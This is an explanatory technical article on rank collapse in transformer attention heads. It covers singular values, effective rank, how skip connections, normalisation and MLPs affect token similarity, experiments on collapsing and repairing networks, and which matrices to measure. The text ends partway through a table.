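# Rank collapse and rank dynamics in transformer attention heads

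## Attention heads, singular values and what rank collapse means

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector of numbers, and updates those vectors through a stack of layers. Attention heads are the components that move information from one token's vector to another's. Each head outputs one vector per token, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its rows occupy. Rank collapse is, roughly, a fall in rank towards one.

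Researchers began using the term "rank collapse" in 2021 for a theoretical failure of very deep attention networks. They later applied it more loosely to several other effects in trained models. Some of these effects ruin a model, while others appear in models that work well. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how an attention head works and a little linear algebra.

### One sequence through one head

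If each word is one token, the sequence "cats chase mice" reaches a layer as three vectors, the rows of a matrix X. The head multiplies X by three learned weight matrices, which gives every token a query, a key and a value. These vectors are much shorter than the full token vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) put the usual head dimension at 64 or 128, while the full token vector in a large model can have tens of thousands of entries. The head in this example has dimension 2.

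Queries and keys determine how much each token reads from each other token. The score of one token for another is the dot product of the first token's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of the head dimension. The softmax function exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by their total to give weights that sum to 1. Before this step, language models apply a causal mask, which sets the score for every later token to minus infinity. This makes the later token's weight zero, so no token can read from those after it.

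Suppose "mice" has the scores 0, 0 and 0.69 for the three tokens. Their exponentials are 1, 1 and 2 (rounded), and the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. "Chase" has equal scores for "cats" and itself, and "cats" can read only from itself. These weights form the attention matrix A. Its product with the value vectors V is the head output, Z = AV:

```
A =  1     0     0       V =  4  0       Z =  4  0
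     0.5   0.5   0            0  4            2  2
     0.25  0.25  0.5          0  2            1  2
```

A layer runs many heads in parallel, concatenates their outputs and multiplies the resulting matrix by a learned output projection matrix. The layer then adds this product, the attention output O, to the residual stream, the running vector for each token. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the projection matrix and summing the results, so each head's contribution to the stream can be treated separately.

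The layer adds O to the old vectors rather than overwriting them, so each token's own representation passes through intact along a route called the skip connection. After attention comes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token's vector separately, and the layer adds its output to the stream too. In the Llama family and most models like it, a normalisation step rescales each token's vector to a standard length before it enters the attention block or the MLP (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*).

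Attention takes weighted averages, and repeated averaging makes the token vectors more alike. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) found that skip connections are the main safeguard against this and that MLPs slow it down. It also argued that layer normalisation plays no role. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) refuted this with counterexamples in which attention with layer normalisation keeps the tokens distinct indefinitely. The causal mask by itself does not stop the tokens from becoming alike, though the paper's bounds suggest that it slows the process.

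### Singular values

Any matrix acts on vectors as a rotation, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation (counting reflections as rotations). The stretch factors are called singular values and are listed from largest to smallest. When the rows of the matrix are token vectors, each singular value measures how strongly the rows together extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The algebraic rank is the number of non-zero singular values.

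Here are two matrices, each with three token vectors as rows:

```
spread rows            near-identical rows
1  0  0                1.1  1    1
0  1  0                1    1.1  1
0  0  1                1    1    1.1

singular values:       singular values:
1, 1, 1                3.1, 0.1, 0.1
```

The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, so each square's share of that total is a fair measure of how much of the matrix lies in its direction. Each direction holds a third of the total in the spread matrix, while one direction holds 99.8% of it in the near-identical matrix. None of the near-identical matrix's singular values is zero, so its algebraic rank is 3, the same as the spread matrix's. Replacing 1.1 with 1.001 gives singular values of 3.001, 0.001 and 0.001, and the rank is still 3.

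Algebraic rank is therefore nearly useless for detecting collapse. Papers instead use continuous measures such as effective rank and stable rank, which are close to 1 for the near-identical matrix and equal to 3 for the spread one. The toy head output Z above has two singular values, about 4.83 and 2.38, and cannot have more because it has only two columns.

### Token vectors that become alike

Rank collapse originally described what happens to token representations as depth increases. Dong and colleagues proved that in a stack of attention layers without skip connections or MLPs, the output approaches a matrix whose rows are all the same. Wu and colleagues measure the distance from that state by subtracting the average row from every row, then taking the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This distance is 1.41 for the spread matrix and 0.14 for the near-identical one, and it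 is zero only when all rows are identical. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, use the same definition but remark in a footnote that "rank collapse" may not be the best name, since the rank can stay full at any distance above zero.

Other papers measure the angles between tokens. *KiteNorm* (2026) uses token alignment, an average correlation over all pairs of tokens, which is 1 when they all point the same way. This is a slightly weaker condition than identical rows, because the vectors can still differ in length. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) also starts from perfectly proportional rows, and describes what happens in actual transformers as partial rank collapse, where many but not all tokens line up with one another.

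Barbero and colleagues distinguish rank collapse from "representational collapse", which occurs with long inputs. When a sequence ends in a repeated token, the final vectors of its last two tokens become almost indistinguishable as the preceding text grows. Rank collapse implies representational collapse, but the last two vectors can converge while the others remain distinct.

### Attention matrices close to rank 1

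"Rank collapse" can also refer to the attention weights A. The rows of a rank-one matrix are proportional to one another, and each row of A sums to 1, so if A has rank one, all its rows are equal. Every token then attends to the sequence with the same weights.

In *When Attention Collapses*, Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) looked for rank collapse in GPT-2 models. For each head, they counted how many singular values it takes to reach 90% of the sum of squares and averaged the count over 100 sequences of 100 tokens. They then took the highest head average in each layer. In a 12-layer model, these layer values averaged 9.48 for layers 5 to 8 and 1.22 for layers 9 to 12. They call such low-rank layers "lazy" and interpret them as averaging almost uniformly over the sequence.

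That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the causal mask. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (Li and Yao, 2026) compares uniform attention with and without the mask. A has rank one without the mask, but with it each token averages over a different stretch of text, and none of the singular values is zero. By the paper's formulas, the squared singular values in Sanyal and colleagues' 100-token setting sum to about 5.19 and the largest singular value is at most 2, so a single direction can account for at most 77% of the total. Uniform causal averaging would therefore have a 90% count of at least 2.

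A causal attention matrix comes close to rank one when most tokens attend mainly to the same early token. The first token can attend only to itself, so if all rows are equal, every token attends only to the first. Heads often come close to this in practice because of attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first, that receive much of a head's attention whatever the content. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B, a large model from Meta, goes to the marker that opens the sequence.

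The two usages are easy to mix up. *Integral Transformer* (2025) defines rank collapse as a falling effective rank of layer representations, but reports the effective rank of attention score matrices. A low-rank A does not imply that the tokens are alike, because the skip connection carries each token's vector past the head. Tokens being alike does not imply a low-rank A either. When all tokens are alike, their keys are too, so attention becomes uniform, and under a causal mask uniform attention gives A full algebraic rank.

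### Narrow outputs from a head or a layer

The head output Z can have no more independent directions than either A or the value vectors. If every token in the toy example attended only to "cats", Z would be three copies of the row (4, 0). Z can have few independent directions even when A has many, if the value vectors span only a few. The head dimension is also a limit, so even without rank collapse, a head with dimension 128 writes at most 128 independent directions into a residual stream that may have thousands.

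In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 10 million token vectors for each type of activation and computed effective rank as a share of the available dimensions. The whole layer's attention output O came to around 60%, while MLP outputs and the residual stream came to around 90%. They call this collapse, but it is much milder than in the earlier cases, since 60% of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions is still more than 2,400 directions. The vectors also come from a large body of text, so the figure describes the space a layer uses over many inputs and is little evidence of whether the tokens of one sequence have merged.

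### Entropy collapse, head collapse and massive activations

Attention entropy collapse is a training failure in which attention becomes fixed on very few tokens. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) track the entropy of each row of the attention matrix A, which is high when a token spreads its attention and zero when it attends to only one token. When they doubled the default learning rate of an image model, entropy fell to near zero and training diverged. They distinguish this from rank collapse, which makes gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) vanish. In entropy collapse, gradients tend to become very large and the attention matrix stays high rank.

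*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) covers both failures in a single analysis of untrained networks. Small initial query and key weights make attention nearly uniform, and the token representations then converge unless the skip connection is strong enough. Large initial weights make attention concentrate on a few arbitrary tokens.

The contrast in rank holds only if different tokens settle on different targets. In general, entropy and rank vary independently, as four extreme patterns show:

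| Attention pattern | Entropy of the rows | Algebraic rank of A |
|---|---|---|
| Every token reads equally from all tokens (no mask) | Highest possible | 1 |
| Every token reads equally from itself and all earlier tokens | Highest the mask allows | Full |
| Every token reads only from itself | Zero | Full |
| Every token reads only from the first token | Zero | 1 |

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, use "head collapse" to mean uneven use of heads, where most of the contribution comes from a fixed subset. The term is unrelated to singular values. They score a head in a standard model by the share of its attention that does not go to the sink, which is the first token. In the standard models they examined, this token's value vector is close to zero, so a head that reads mostly from it adds little to the residual stream.

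Massive activations are extremely large values in a few entries of a particular token's residual stream vector, usually the first token's. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers usually treat them as the cause of attention sinks. However, Sun and colleagues could suppress either one separately without making the model worse at predicting text.

### What a low rank might mean

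A low or falling rank sometimes means that the model has stopped working. In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) trained small language models of 9 to 11 million parameters and then weakened their skip connections until the token vectors collapsed. The models' prediction loss rose to between 7.55 and 7.63 nats, about the loss of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone, and further training did not restore their performance.

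However, a return to normal rank did not mean that a network had fully recovered. When Hofmann and Mäder restored the skip connections, 42 networks recovered their rank, but all of them still ended with a loss 0.21 to 0.56 nats higher than that of an undamaged network at the same step. They suggest that lost training time may explain part of the gap.

Barbero and colleagues report that 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks, which push A towards rank one. They argue that the sinks help by limiting how much the tokens mix. If they are right, low-rank attention matrices in a working model could help keep the token vectors from collapsing.

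## Why stacked attention layers make token representations alike

Stacked attention layers repeatedly average the token representations. An example with two tokens shows how fast this can make them alike and how much a skip connection changes the effect.

### Two tokens and ten layers

Suppose every layer has a single head with the same attention matrix A, and ignore the value and output weights for now. Without a skip connection, each layer multiplies the token vectors by A. With a skip connection, the layer adds that product to its input, which is the same as multiplying by I + A, where I is the identity matrix.

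```
A =  0.75  0.25        I + A =  1.75  0.25
     0.25  0.75                 0.25  1.75
```

Under A alone, each token becomes three quarters of its old value plus a quarter of the other token's. The average of the two tokens stays the same, and the difference between them halves, because 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Under I + A, the difference grows 1.5-fold per layer, but the average doubles. The table shows this for two tokens that start as the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1).

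| After ten layers | Attention only | With skip connection |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the average token | 1 | 1,024 |
| Growth of the difference | 1/1024 | 57.7 |
| Growth of the difference relative to the average | 1/1024 | 0.056 |
| Angle between the tokens | 0.11° | 6.4° |

Whether the skip connection prevented collapse depends on how the measure is normalised. The distance that Wu and colleagues use, which is based on deviations from the average row, has grown 58-fold, indicating no collapse. Any measure that ignores overall size indicates the opposite, because the token matrix's two singular values, both initially 1, are now 1,024 and 57.7, so its effective rank has fallen towards 1. The relative measure usually matters more for the next layer, since most current models rescale every token vector before applying attention.

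The example leaves out the value and output weights, which multiply every token by the same matrix. They cannot separate two identical tokens, but they can stretch the direction in which two tokens differ. This value matrix doubles differences along (1, −1) and leaves the shared direction (1, 1) alone:

```
V =  1.5  -0.5
    -0.5   1.5
```

With these weights, AV equals the identity matrix, so every layer leaves both tokens unchanged, even without a skip connection. Averaging alone therefore does not guarantee collapse. The theorems below differ mainly in what they assume about the value weights and A.

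### The doubly exponential bound

The example holds A fixed, but in a real network A depends on the tokens, which creates a feedback loop. As the tokens become more alike, so do their queries and keys. The rows of A then approach one another, and the next layer averages the tokens more thoroughly.

Dong and colleagues turned this feedback into a theorem. They define the residual of a token matrix X as what is left after subtracting the one row vector x that best fits all the rows:

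```
res(X) = X − 1xᵀ
```

Here 1 is a column of ones, so 1xᵀ is a matrix whose rows all equal x. To get the residual's size r, they take absolute values of the entries, multiply the largest row sum by the largest column sum, and take the square root. For L layers of H heads each, with no skip connections or MLPs, they prove that

```
r_L  ≤  c^((3^L − 1)/2) · r_0^(3^L)        where c = 4βH / √d
```

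Here r_0 is the size of the input's residual and d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. In every head, the size of the combined query-key matrix times the size of the combined value-output matrix is at most β.

The powers of three come from the behaviour of one layer, where the new residual is at most c·r³. Each token can be written as the shared vector x plus its own deviation. Softmax ignores a constant added to all the scores in one row, so any part of a score that depends only on the query token drops out. Any part that depends only on the key token is the same in every row, so it changes every token's weights in the same way. The rows of A can therefore differ only through products of two deviations, which are of order r². If the rows were identical, every token would receive the same average and the residual would be zero after that layer. The new residual therefore comes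 from the difference between the rows, of order r², applied to the deviations, of order r.

If u = r√c, each layer cubes the bound on u. When u starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, 0.002 and 0.000000007 over three layers, whereas halving it three times would only reach 0.0625. This convergence is doubly exponential because the exponent grows exponentially with depth. When u starts at 1.1, however, the bound rises to 1.33, 2.36 and 13.1, so it doesn't guarantee convergence. The theorem therefore applies only when the tokens are already fairly similar, and how similar they must be depends on the size of the weights. Dong and colleagues state the condition as 4βH < √d together with a small starting residual, and they report that collapse also occurs well outside this condition in practice.

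Their main test ran BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, before and after training, on 32 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. They measured the residual of each layer's output as a fraction of the output's total size. This fraction fell rapidly in all three models when the skip connections were removed, while the complete transformers avoided the collapse. Leaving the MLPs in did not seem to help. They caution that this is hardly a fair test, because an MLP trained with skip connections receives very unfamiliar inputs once they are removed.

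With skip connections, the network's output can be written as a sum over routes. At each layer, a route either passes through one of the H heads or skips the layer, and the route that skips every layer delivers the input unchanged. Long routes average the token representations many times and lose the differences between them, while short routes keep those differences. In small transformers trained on three toy tasks, routes through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 when run alone, and long routes did little better than guessing. These results fit the explanation, but long routes could also fail alone for other reasons, since the network was trained as a whole.

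They prove only that, in networks with skip connections, infinitely many settings of the weights keep the residual from shrinking. Their simplest example sets all the value weights to zero, so that attention does nothing. They leave a tight lower bound for these networks as an open problem.

### How far skip connections protect an untrained network

In *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) calculated the effect of skip connections when the weights are still random. They assumed uniform attention, which attention with random weights approaches as the query and key vectors gain dimensions, and replaced the MLP's nonlinearity with a linear function.

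Under uniform attention, a head outputs only the average token, transformed by its value weights. The sum of squared entries of the token matrix has two parts, one due to the average token and one due to deviations from it. By the paper's formulas, each attention layer on average doubles the first part and leaves the second unchanged, while the MLP scales both equally. For two tokens that start out perpendicular, the expected correlation reaches 0.9995 after 12 layers. It tends to 1 as depth increases, so in the limit the tokens align perfectly despite the skip connections.

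The remedy is to multiply each block's output by 1/√L before adding it to the stream. The average token's part then grows by a factor of 1 + 1/L per layer, so its total growth over L layers never exceeds a factor of e, about 2.72. With this scaling, the same two tokens reach a correlation of 0.45 after 12 layers and at most about 0.46 at any depth.

A high correlation between tokens also interferes with learning. Noci and colleagues prove, again for uniform attention, that the gradients of the query and key weights are zero if all tokens are identical. These weights determine how much each token attends to the others, which makes no difference when all tokens are the same. In a simplified model where every pair of tokens has correlation ρ, the sensitivity of a layer's output to the query weights is proportional to 1 − ρ. At a correlation of 0.99, it is 1% of its value for uncorrelated tokens.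 Sensitivity to the value weights grows as ρ increases.

This imbalance might help explain why transformers usually need Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. On German-to-English translation with the standard architecture, plain gradient descent scored 31.36 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, while Adam scored 35.39. Removing layer normalisation, applying the 1/√L scaling and adjusting the softmax raised the gradient descent score to 35.69.

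Dropout weakens the conclusion about unscaled skip connections. During training, it sets random entries to zero, and because these entries differ from token to token, it keeps adding new differences between tokens. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) finds, in both theory and simulation, that with dropout the similarity between tokens at initialisation settles below 1.

### Masks and layer normalisation

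Wu and colleagues found that sparse or local masks, which let each token attend to only a few others, can slow collapse because information needs more layers to spread through the sequence. Pure attention still collapses exponentially under these masks.

Their results on layer normalisation depend on the value weights. For some classes of value matrices, attention with layer normalisation still collapses exponentially. For others, the tokens can settle into an equilibrium of any rank from one to full. The value matrix V above shows roughly how this can happen, since it restores exactly the differences that averaging removes.

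The position of the normalisation step also affects how quickly tokens align. The original transformer normalised the residual stream after each addition (Post-Norm). Most current models normalise only the copy of the stream that enters each block (Pre-Norm). In the two-token example, if the attention block reads both tokens rescaled to length 1, its output stays about the same size while the stream keeps growing, so each layer mixes the tokens proportionally less than the one before. After ten layers, the difference relative to the average is 0.31 of its starting value instead of 0.056, and the tokens are 34° apart instead of 6.4°. Noci and colleagues also saw slower alignment with Pre-Norm in their simulations.

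Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, found a similar pattern in the backward direction. Gradients are carried back through the layers by the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a network's output with respect to its input. Everett studied stacks of MLP blocks without attention, so the results apply to attention only by analogy. Each block removes some of the Jacobian's directions, and a skip connection lets gradients bypass the block. When only every fourth block has a skip connection, the Jacobian's effective rank falls through the blocks and jumps back up at each skip.

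How much rank remains depends on the size of a block's contribution relative to the skip connection. Under Pre-Norm, this ratio shrinks as the residual stream grows, and the effective rank levels off. Post-Norm rescales the stream to a standard size at every block, which keeps the ratio constant, and the rank falls towards zero. The normalisation step also removes a direction, but this accounts for at most 0.4% of the full rank.

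Everett then trained such networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The Pre-Norm networks kept an effective rank above 20% of their width at initialisation, and all of them trained. When the effective rank of Post-Norm networks had fallen to 1–2% of their width, accuracy dropped towards the 10% expected from guessing. Scaling the blocks by 1/√L, the remedy for token similarity, also made the initial gradient rank independent of depth. The drawback of this kind of protection is that a block that barely changes the stream also computes little. Everett suggests that this is why researchers can often remove single deep layers from trained Pre-Norm language models with little loss of performance.

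### What MLPs contribute

An MLP gives identical outputs for identical tokens, so it cannot undo a complete collapse, but it can magnify small differences before they disappear. In Dong and colleagues' bound, adding MLPs multiplies c by the largest factor by which an MLP can stretch the distance between two inputs. A larger factor weakens the guarantee of collapse but also makes the network more sensitive to small changes in its input.

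Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that skip connections are enough to prevent collapse and that MLPs are needed instead to create nonlinear features that attention cannot produce efficiently. Cirrincione describes Dong and colleagues as treating the MLP as the remedy, but they gave the main role to skip connections.

The evidence comes from BERT-base, a 12-layer model, run on Wikipedia text. With skip connections, the token matrix kept an average rank of 63.7 through the last layer. Without them, the rank fell from 64 to 1 by layer 6 and stayed there for every sentence. Both versions kept their MLPs, so the experiment shows that trained MLPs cannot make up for missing skip connections. It does not test whether skip connections would preserve the rank without MLPs.

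For that second claim Cirrincione relies on a theorem that attention with a skip connection raises the rank of "almost every" input that has less than full rank. "Almost every" allows exceptions that form a set with no volume (measure zero). All inputs of less than full rank already form such a set, so the theorem as stated would hold even if attention raised the rank of none of them. The theorem also concerns algebraic rank, which stays at 2 in the two-token example while the angle shrinks from 90° to 6.4°. Cirrincione's result that layer normalisation leaves rank unchanged under mild conditions concerns algebraic rank too, so it is compatible with the work of Wu and colleagues.

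An MLP can also create a shared direction. ReLU, a common activation function, never outputs negative values. If each block added these outputs directly to the residual stream, every layer's contribution would have a positive component in the same direction, and these components would accumulate. In Everett's 512-layer networks, this direction accounted for nearly all of the sum of squares. Transformer MLPs have a second weight matrix after the activation, which sends each layer's contribution in an unrelated direction. With that matrix, the top direction's share was 70%. The rows in this test were separate inputs rather than tokens of one sequence, so this effect is different from averaging by attention, but it could lower a rank measurement in the same way.

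### Longer sequences

*Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024) describes a form of collapse that needs only one layer. The setting is a randomly initialised head without a mask that reads T perpendicular tokens. As T grows, the largest singular value of A tends to 1 and the second largest shrinks like 2σ/√T, where σ depends on the scale of the initial query and key weights. If σ is 1, the second largest is about 0.2 at 100 tokens and 0.02 at 10,000. *Mind the Gap* calls the difference between the two singular values the spectral gap.

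They use the gap to derive what they call rank collapse in width, in which the stable rank of the covariance matrix XXᵀ, where X is now the head's output, tends to 1 as the sequence gets longer. They describe this as the tokens converging to a single point, but that is a stronger claim than the theorem proves. The squares of A's many small singular values add up to about σ² however long the sequence is. The top direction of A therefore accounts for only 1/(1 + σ²) of the sum of squares, which is also the typical cosine between two output tokens. Both are 0.5 when σ is 1.

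The singular values of the covariance matrix are the squares of those of X, which makes the small ones negligible. Its stable rank can therefore approach 1 while the tokens still point in clearly different directions. But common initialisation schemes make σ small when the query and key vectors are long. Attention is then nearly uniform, so the outputs are almost identical.

The proposed fix subtracts 1/T from every attention weight, which removes the uniform part of A. The stable rank of the covariance matrix then grows in proportion to T. In deep networks the fix slows collapse but doesn't stop it, because a product of many random value matrices also concentrates in a few directions. Nait Saada and colleagues found that this happens even when every token attends only to itself. If attention is exactly uniform, the subtraction makes every weight zero, so the head outputs zero.

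They observed collapse with both depth and sequence length in untrained encoders of the BERT family, and the gap persisted for real text, whose tokens are not perpendicular. They also suggest that it explains the success of the Differential Transformer, an architecture that subtracts one softmax attention matrix from another. Their analysis covers only initialisation, so this explanation remains a conjecture about training.

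### Collapsing a network and trying to repair it

Hofmann and Mäder caused rank collapse midway through training and then tried to reverse it. They used Pre-Norm language models with 12 or 24 layers and multiplied the skip connections by a factor α, which stayed at 1 for 1,500 steps and then fell gradually to 0.02 by step 3,000.

The stable rank of the last block's token vectors was computed every ten steps, after subtracting the average token. A network counted as collapsed when its stable rank was below 1.5. It counted as recovered once the median over 50 steps reached half the healthy value, a threshold of 3.95 for 12 layers and 3.86 for 24. Because the average is subtracted, a stable rank near 1 means that the remaining differences between tokens lie along a single line, but it doesn't show how large those differences are.

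The main study produced ten collapsed networks, five at each depth. Two of the 12-layer networks recovered almost immediately without treatment, leaving eight. A replication with new random seeds added ten more, all of which stayed collapsed. The researchers continued training copies of these 18 networks for 4,000 steps under different treatments.

The researchers trained some copies with an extra loss term that rewarded higher rank. The gradient of a simple penalty on low rank fades to zero as the rank approaches 1, so they also designed a hinge term whose gradient keeps its size at the collapse, and tried a third term based on the cosines between tokens. In other copies, they restored the skip connections, either gradually or in one step.

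| Treatment | Recovered, main study | Recovered, replication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Extra loss term (five versions) | 0 of 8 for each | 0 of 10 for each |
| α raised gradually to 1 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| α set at once to 0.1 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 10 |
| α set at once to 0.3 | 7 of 8 | 9 of 10 |
| α set at once to 0.6 | 8 of 8 | – |

The extra loss terms were used with α still at 0.02, so they had to counteract the collapse while its cause remained. They did not fail because they were too weak. The hinge term's gradient was about 9% as large as the ordinary loss's gradient, and 31% when the term was made four times as strong. Exempting the extra gradients from clipping, a routine cap on gradient size, did not help either, even with the hinge term at ten times its original strength.

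The problem was which weights the gradients reached. Attention in the collapsed networks was close to uniform, and in 17 of the 18, the query and key weights received a gradient below one millionth in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. Noci and colleagues had derived this effect for untrained networks, and it also appears in these trained ones. In the 12-layer networks, the hinge term's gradient on the attention weights was 0.34 in the first block and only 0.0006 in the last. The hinge term spread the token representations apart near the input, but they became alike again in later blocks.

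Setting α to 1 immediately raised the query and key gradients by a factor of about ten million or more, without changing any weights. In 14 of the 18 networks, the rank was still below the recovery threshold at that point, so the rest of the recovery came from further training.

Recovery required a much stronger skip connection than the one at which collapse began. The networks collapsed when α reached 0.02 to 0.03. When α rose gradually, the 12-layer networks recovered at values between 0.25 and 1, and the 24-layer networks recovered only at 1. Setting α to 0.3 immediately after collapse rescued eight of the ten 24-layer networks, but doing so after 500 or more extra steps in the collapsed state rescued none. The researchers did not identify what changes during that time.

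Hofmann and Mäder lowered the rank a second way, by multiplying the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps in eight new 24-layer networks with intact skip connections. The rank fell below 1.5 within ten steps, but this time gradients still reached the query and key weights, and all eight networks recovered without treatment after 1,110 to 3,540 steps. Their loss remained 0.86 to 1.04 nats higher than that of matched networks whose learning rate was not raised. After a 32-fold increase, no network recovered within 4,000 steps, although the rank was rising.

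The gradient measurement supports the explanation of why the added losses failed, at least in models of this size, but there is little reason to prefer it to the network's excess loss as a warning signal. In one test, the two predicted recovery about equally well. Among the networks with the 16-fold burst, excess loss could rank recovery times, but the gradient measurement could not.

### What to expect in an ordinary trained transformer

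An ordinary language model has full-strength skip connections and normalises only the input to each block. The theory suggests that its token representations will tend to gain a shared component as they pass through the layers. Scale-free measures such as effective rank could then fall with depth even while the distances between tokens grow, so neither can be inferred from the other.

Complete collapse looks unlikely when skip connections are intact. Hofmann and Mäder tried to cause it by raising weight decay or enlarging the initial weights up to 16-fold, but none of the 24 runs collapsed. Even with α reduced to 0.03, all their 12-layer networks kept their rank. Successful training is also some evidence against collapse, since the query and key weights could hardly have learned useful attention patterns if the tokens had been identical throughout. However, the BERT experiments suggest that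 removing the skip connections from a trained model would make its token vectors collapse within a few layers.

The theorems do not predict how similar a trained model's token representations will be. Noci et al. and Nait Saada et al. proved theirs for random initial weights, which training changes. The bound from Dong et al. also applies to trained weights, but it can guarantee collapse only in networks without skip connections.

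## Choosing which matrix to measure

Theory does not settle how much rank a trained model keeps, so researchers have to measure it. A single head involves several matrices, and measuring different ones can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. In the table below, n is the number of tokens in a text, N is the number of texts, d_h is the head dimension and d is the length of the full token vector.

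| Matrix | Size | Highest possible rank | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value or output weights | d × d_h | d_h | What could the head do with any input? |
| Attention scores, before softmax | n × n | n or d_h, whichever is smaller | How many patterns of matching between tokens does this text produce? |
| Attention matrix A | n × n | n | Do tokens read from different places? |
| Head output Z over the tokens of one text | n × d_h | n or d_h, whichever is smaller | Do positions receive different information? |
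| Z at one position over many texts | N × d_h | N or d_h, whichever is smaller | Does the head respond to content? |
| Projected head output (Z times the head's slice of the output projection) | n × d | n or d_h, whichever is smaller | What does the head add to the residual stream? |
| Attention output O | n × d | n or d, whichever is smaller | What do all the layer's heads add together? |

### The head output over tokens and over texts

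Suppose a head identifies the topic of a text and sends it to every position. Across the tokens of one text, the rows of Z are identical, so the effective rank is 1. At one position across texts on many topics, the rows differ and the rank can be high. A head whose output depends only on position shows the reverse pattern.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, measured Z at one position over 2,000 synthetic sequences of 256 tokens and took a rank near 1 as a sign that the head ignores content. However, a head that writes along a single direction, strongly for some texts and not at all for others, also scores 1 even though it responds to content. A large constant output can also hide a smaller, varied response, because Xu's procedure does not subtract the average row.

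The singular values of Z also depend partly on an arbitrary scale. In the "cats chase mice" example, dividing the second column of the value weights by 10 and multiplying the matching row of the output projection by 10 leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but it changes the singular values of Z from 4.83 and 2.38 to 4.58 and 0.25. The projected head output stays the same, so it is the safer choice for comparing different heads or models. Z is smaller and works well for comparing one head's behaviour on different inputs.

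### Ceilings and sample size

A head with dimension 64 cannot score above 64, and with only 60 rows it cannot score above 60. Chance differences between directions lower the score further when rows are scarce. Random matrix theory gives the typical effective rank of a matrix of independent random numbers with 64 columns:

| Rows | Highest possible rank | Typical effective rank of random numbers |
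|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 128 | 64 | 59 |
| 256 | 64 | 62 |
| 6,000 | 64 | 64 |

Pure noise would produce a score of 50 from 60 rows, but the same score from 6,000 rows means the head clearly favours some directions over others.

The number of distinct inputs can also limit the rank. In *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) measured a small network without attention on 4,096 token positions, with 64 numbers per position. The initial effective rank of this matrix was only 16.0. The vocabulary had 16 tokens and the network processed each position independently, so the matrix had at most 16 different rows.

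The maximum possible rank of the attention matrix A rises with the length of the text. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (Haggi-Mani and Rish, 2026) fitted a power law to the growth of A's effective rank over lengths of 16 to 128 tokens in small transformers without a causal mask. The exponents ranged from about 0.005 to 0.43, depending on the layer and the data. At the highest exponent, A's effective rank is about 2.4 times as high for a text eight times as long. Comparisons of A's rank should therefore use texts of equal length.

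### Causal attention always has full algebraic rank

Under a causal mask, A can never have an algebraic rank of 1 if the text has more than one token. *Kronecker Mask and Interpretive Prompts are Language-Action Video Learners* (2025) gives a short proof for a video model, and the same argument applies to language models:

1. The mask makes every weight above the diagonal zero, so A is lower triangular.
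2. Exponentials of finite scores are always positive, so every token gives itself some weight and the whole diagonal is positive.
3. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. Here that product is positive, so A is invertible and has full rank.

A head in which every token reads only from the first is thus a limit that softmax can approach but not reach. This matrix comes close:

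```
A =  1      0      0
     0.99   0.01   0
     0.99   0.005  0.005
```

The matrix has determinant 0.00005 and singular values of about 1.72, 0.007 and 0.004. Its algebraic rank is therefore 3, but the largest singular value accounts for more than 99.99% of the sum of squared singular values. In a causal model, "rank-one attention" can only mean approximately rank one in this sense.

Multiplying by an invertible matrix preserves rank, so Z has the same algebraic rank as the value vectors V. A causal head can shrink differences between tokens almost to zero, but in exact arithmetic it cannot remove a direction entirely. In practice, 16-bit storage can round very small attention weights to zero, which can make the ranks differ. Xu used 32-bit numbers for early checkpoints of the language model Pythia 1B because some attention values were too small for the 16-bit format.

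### High-rank weights and low-rank activity

Weight matrices usually show little sign of rank collapse. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, which have dimension 64. Every query, key, value and output weight matrix had algebraic rank 64, and the mean effective rank was close to that maximum. Some heads had noticeably lower effective rank, especially in their output weights.

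The scores that these weights produce on real text can use far fewer directions than the weights do. Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, measured both in five language models, using 256 tokens from each of five books. Lee counted how many singular values it takes to reach 90% of the sum of their squares, first for the product of the query and key weights and then for the scores after subtracting each row's average. The table gives the median over heads.

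| Model | Head dimension | Query-key weights | Attention scores |
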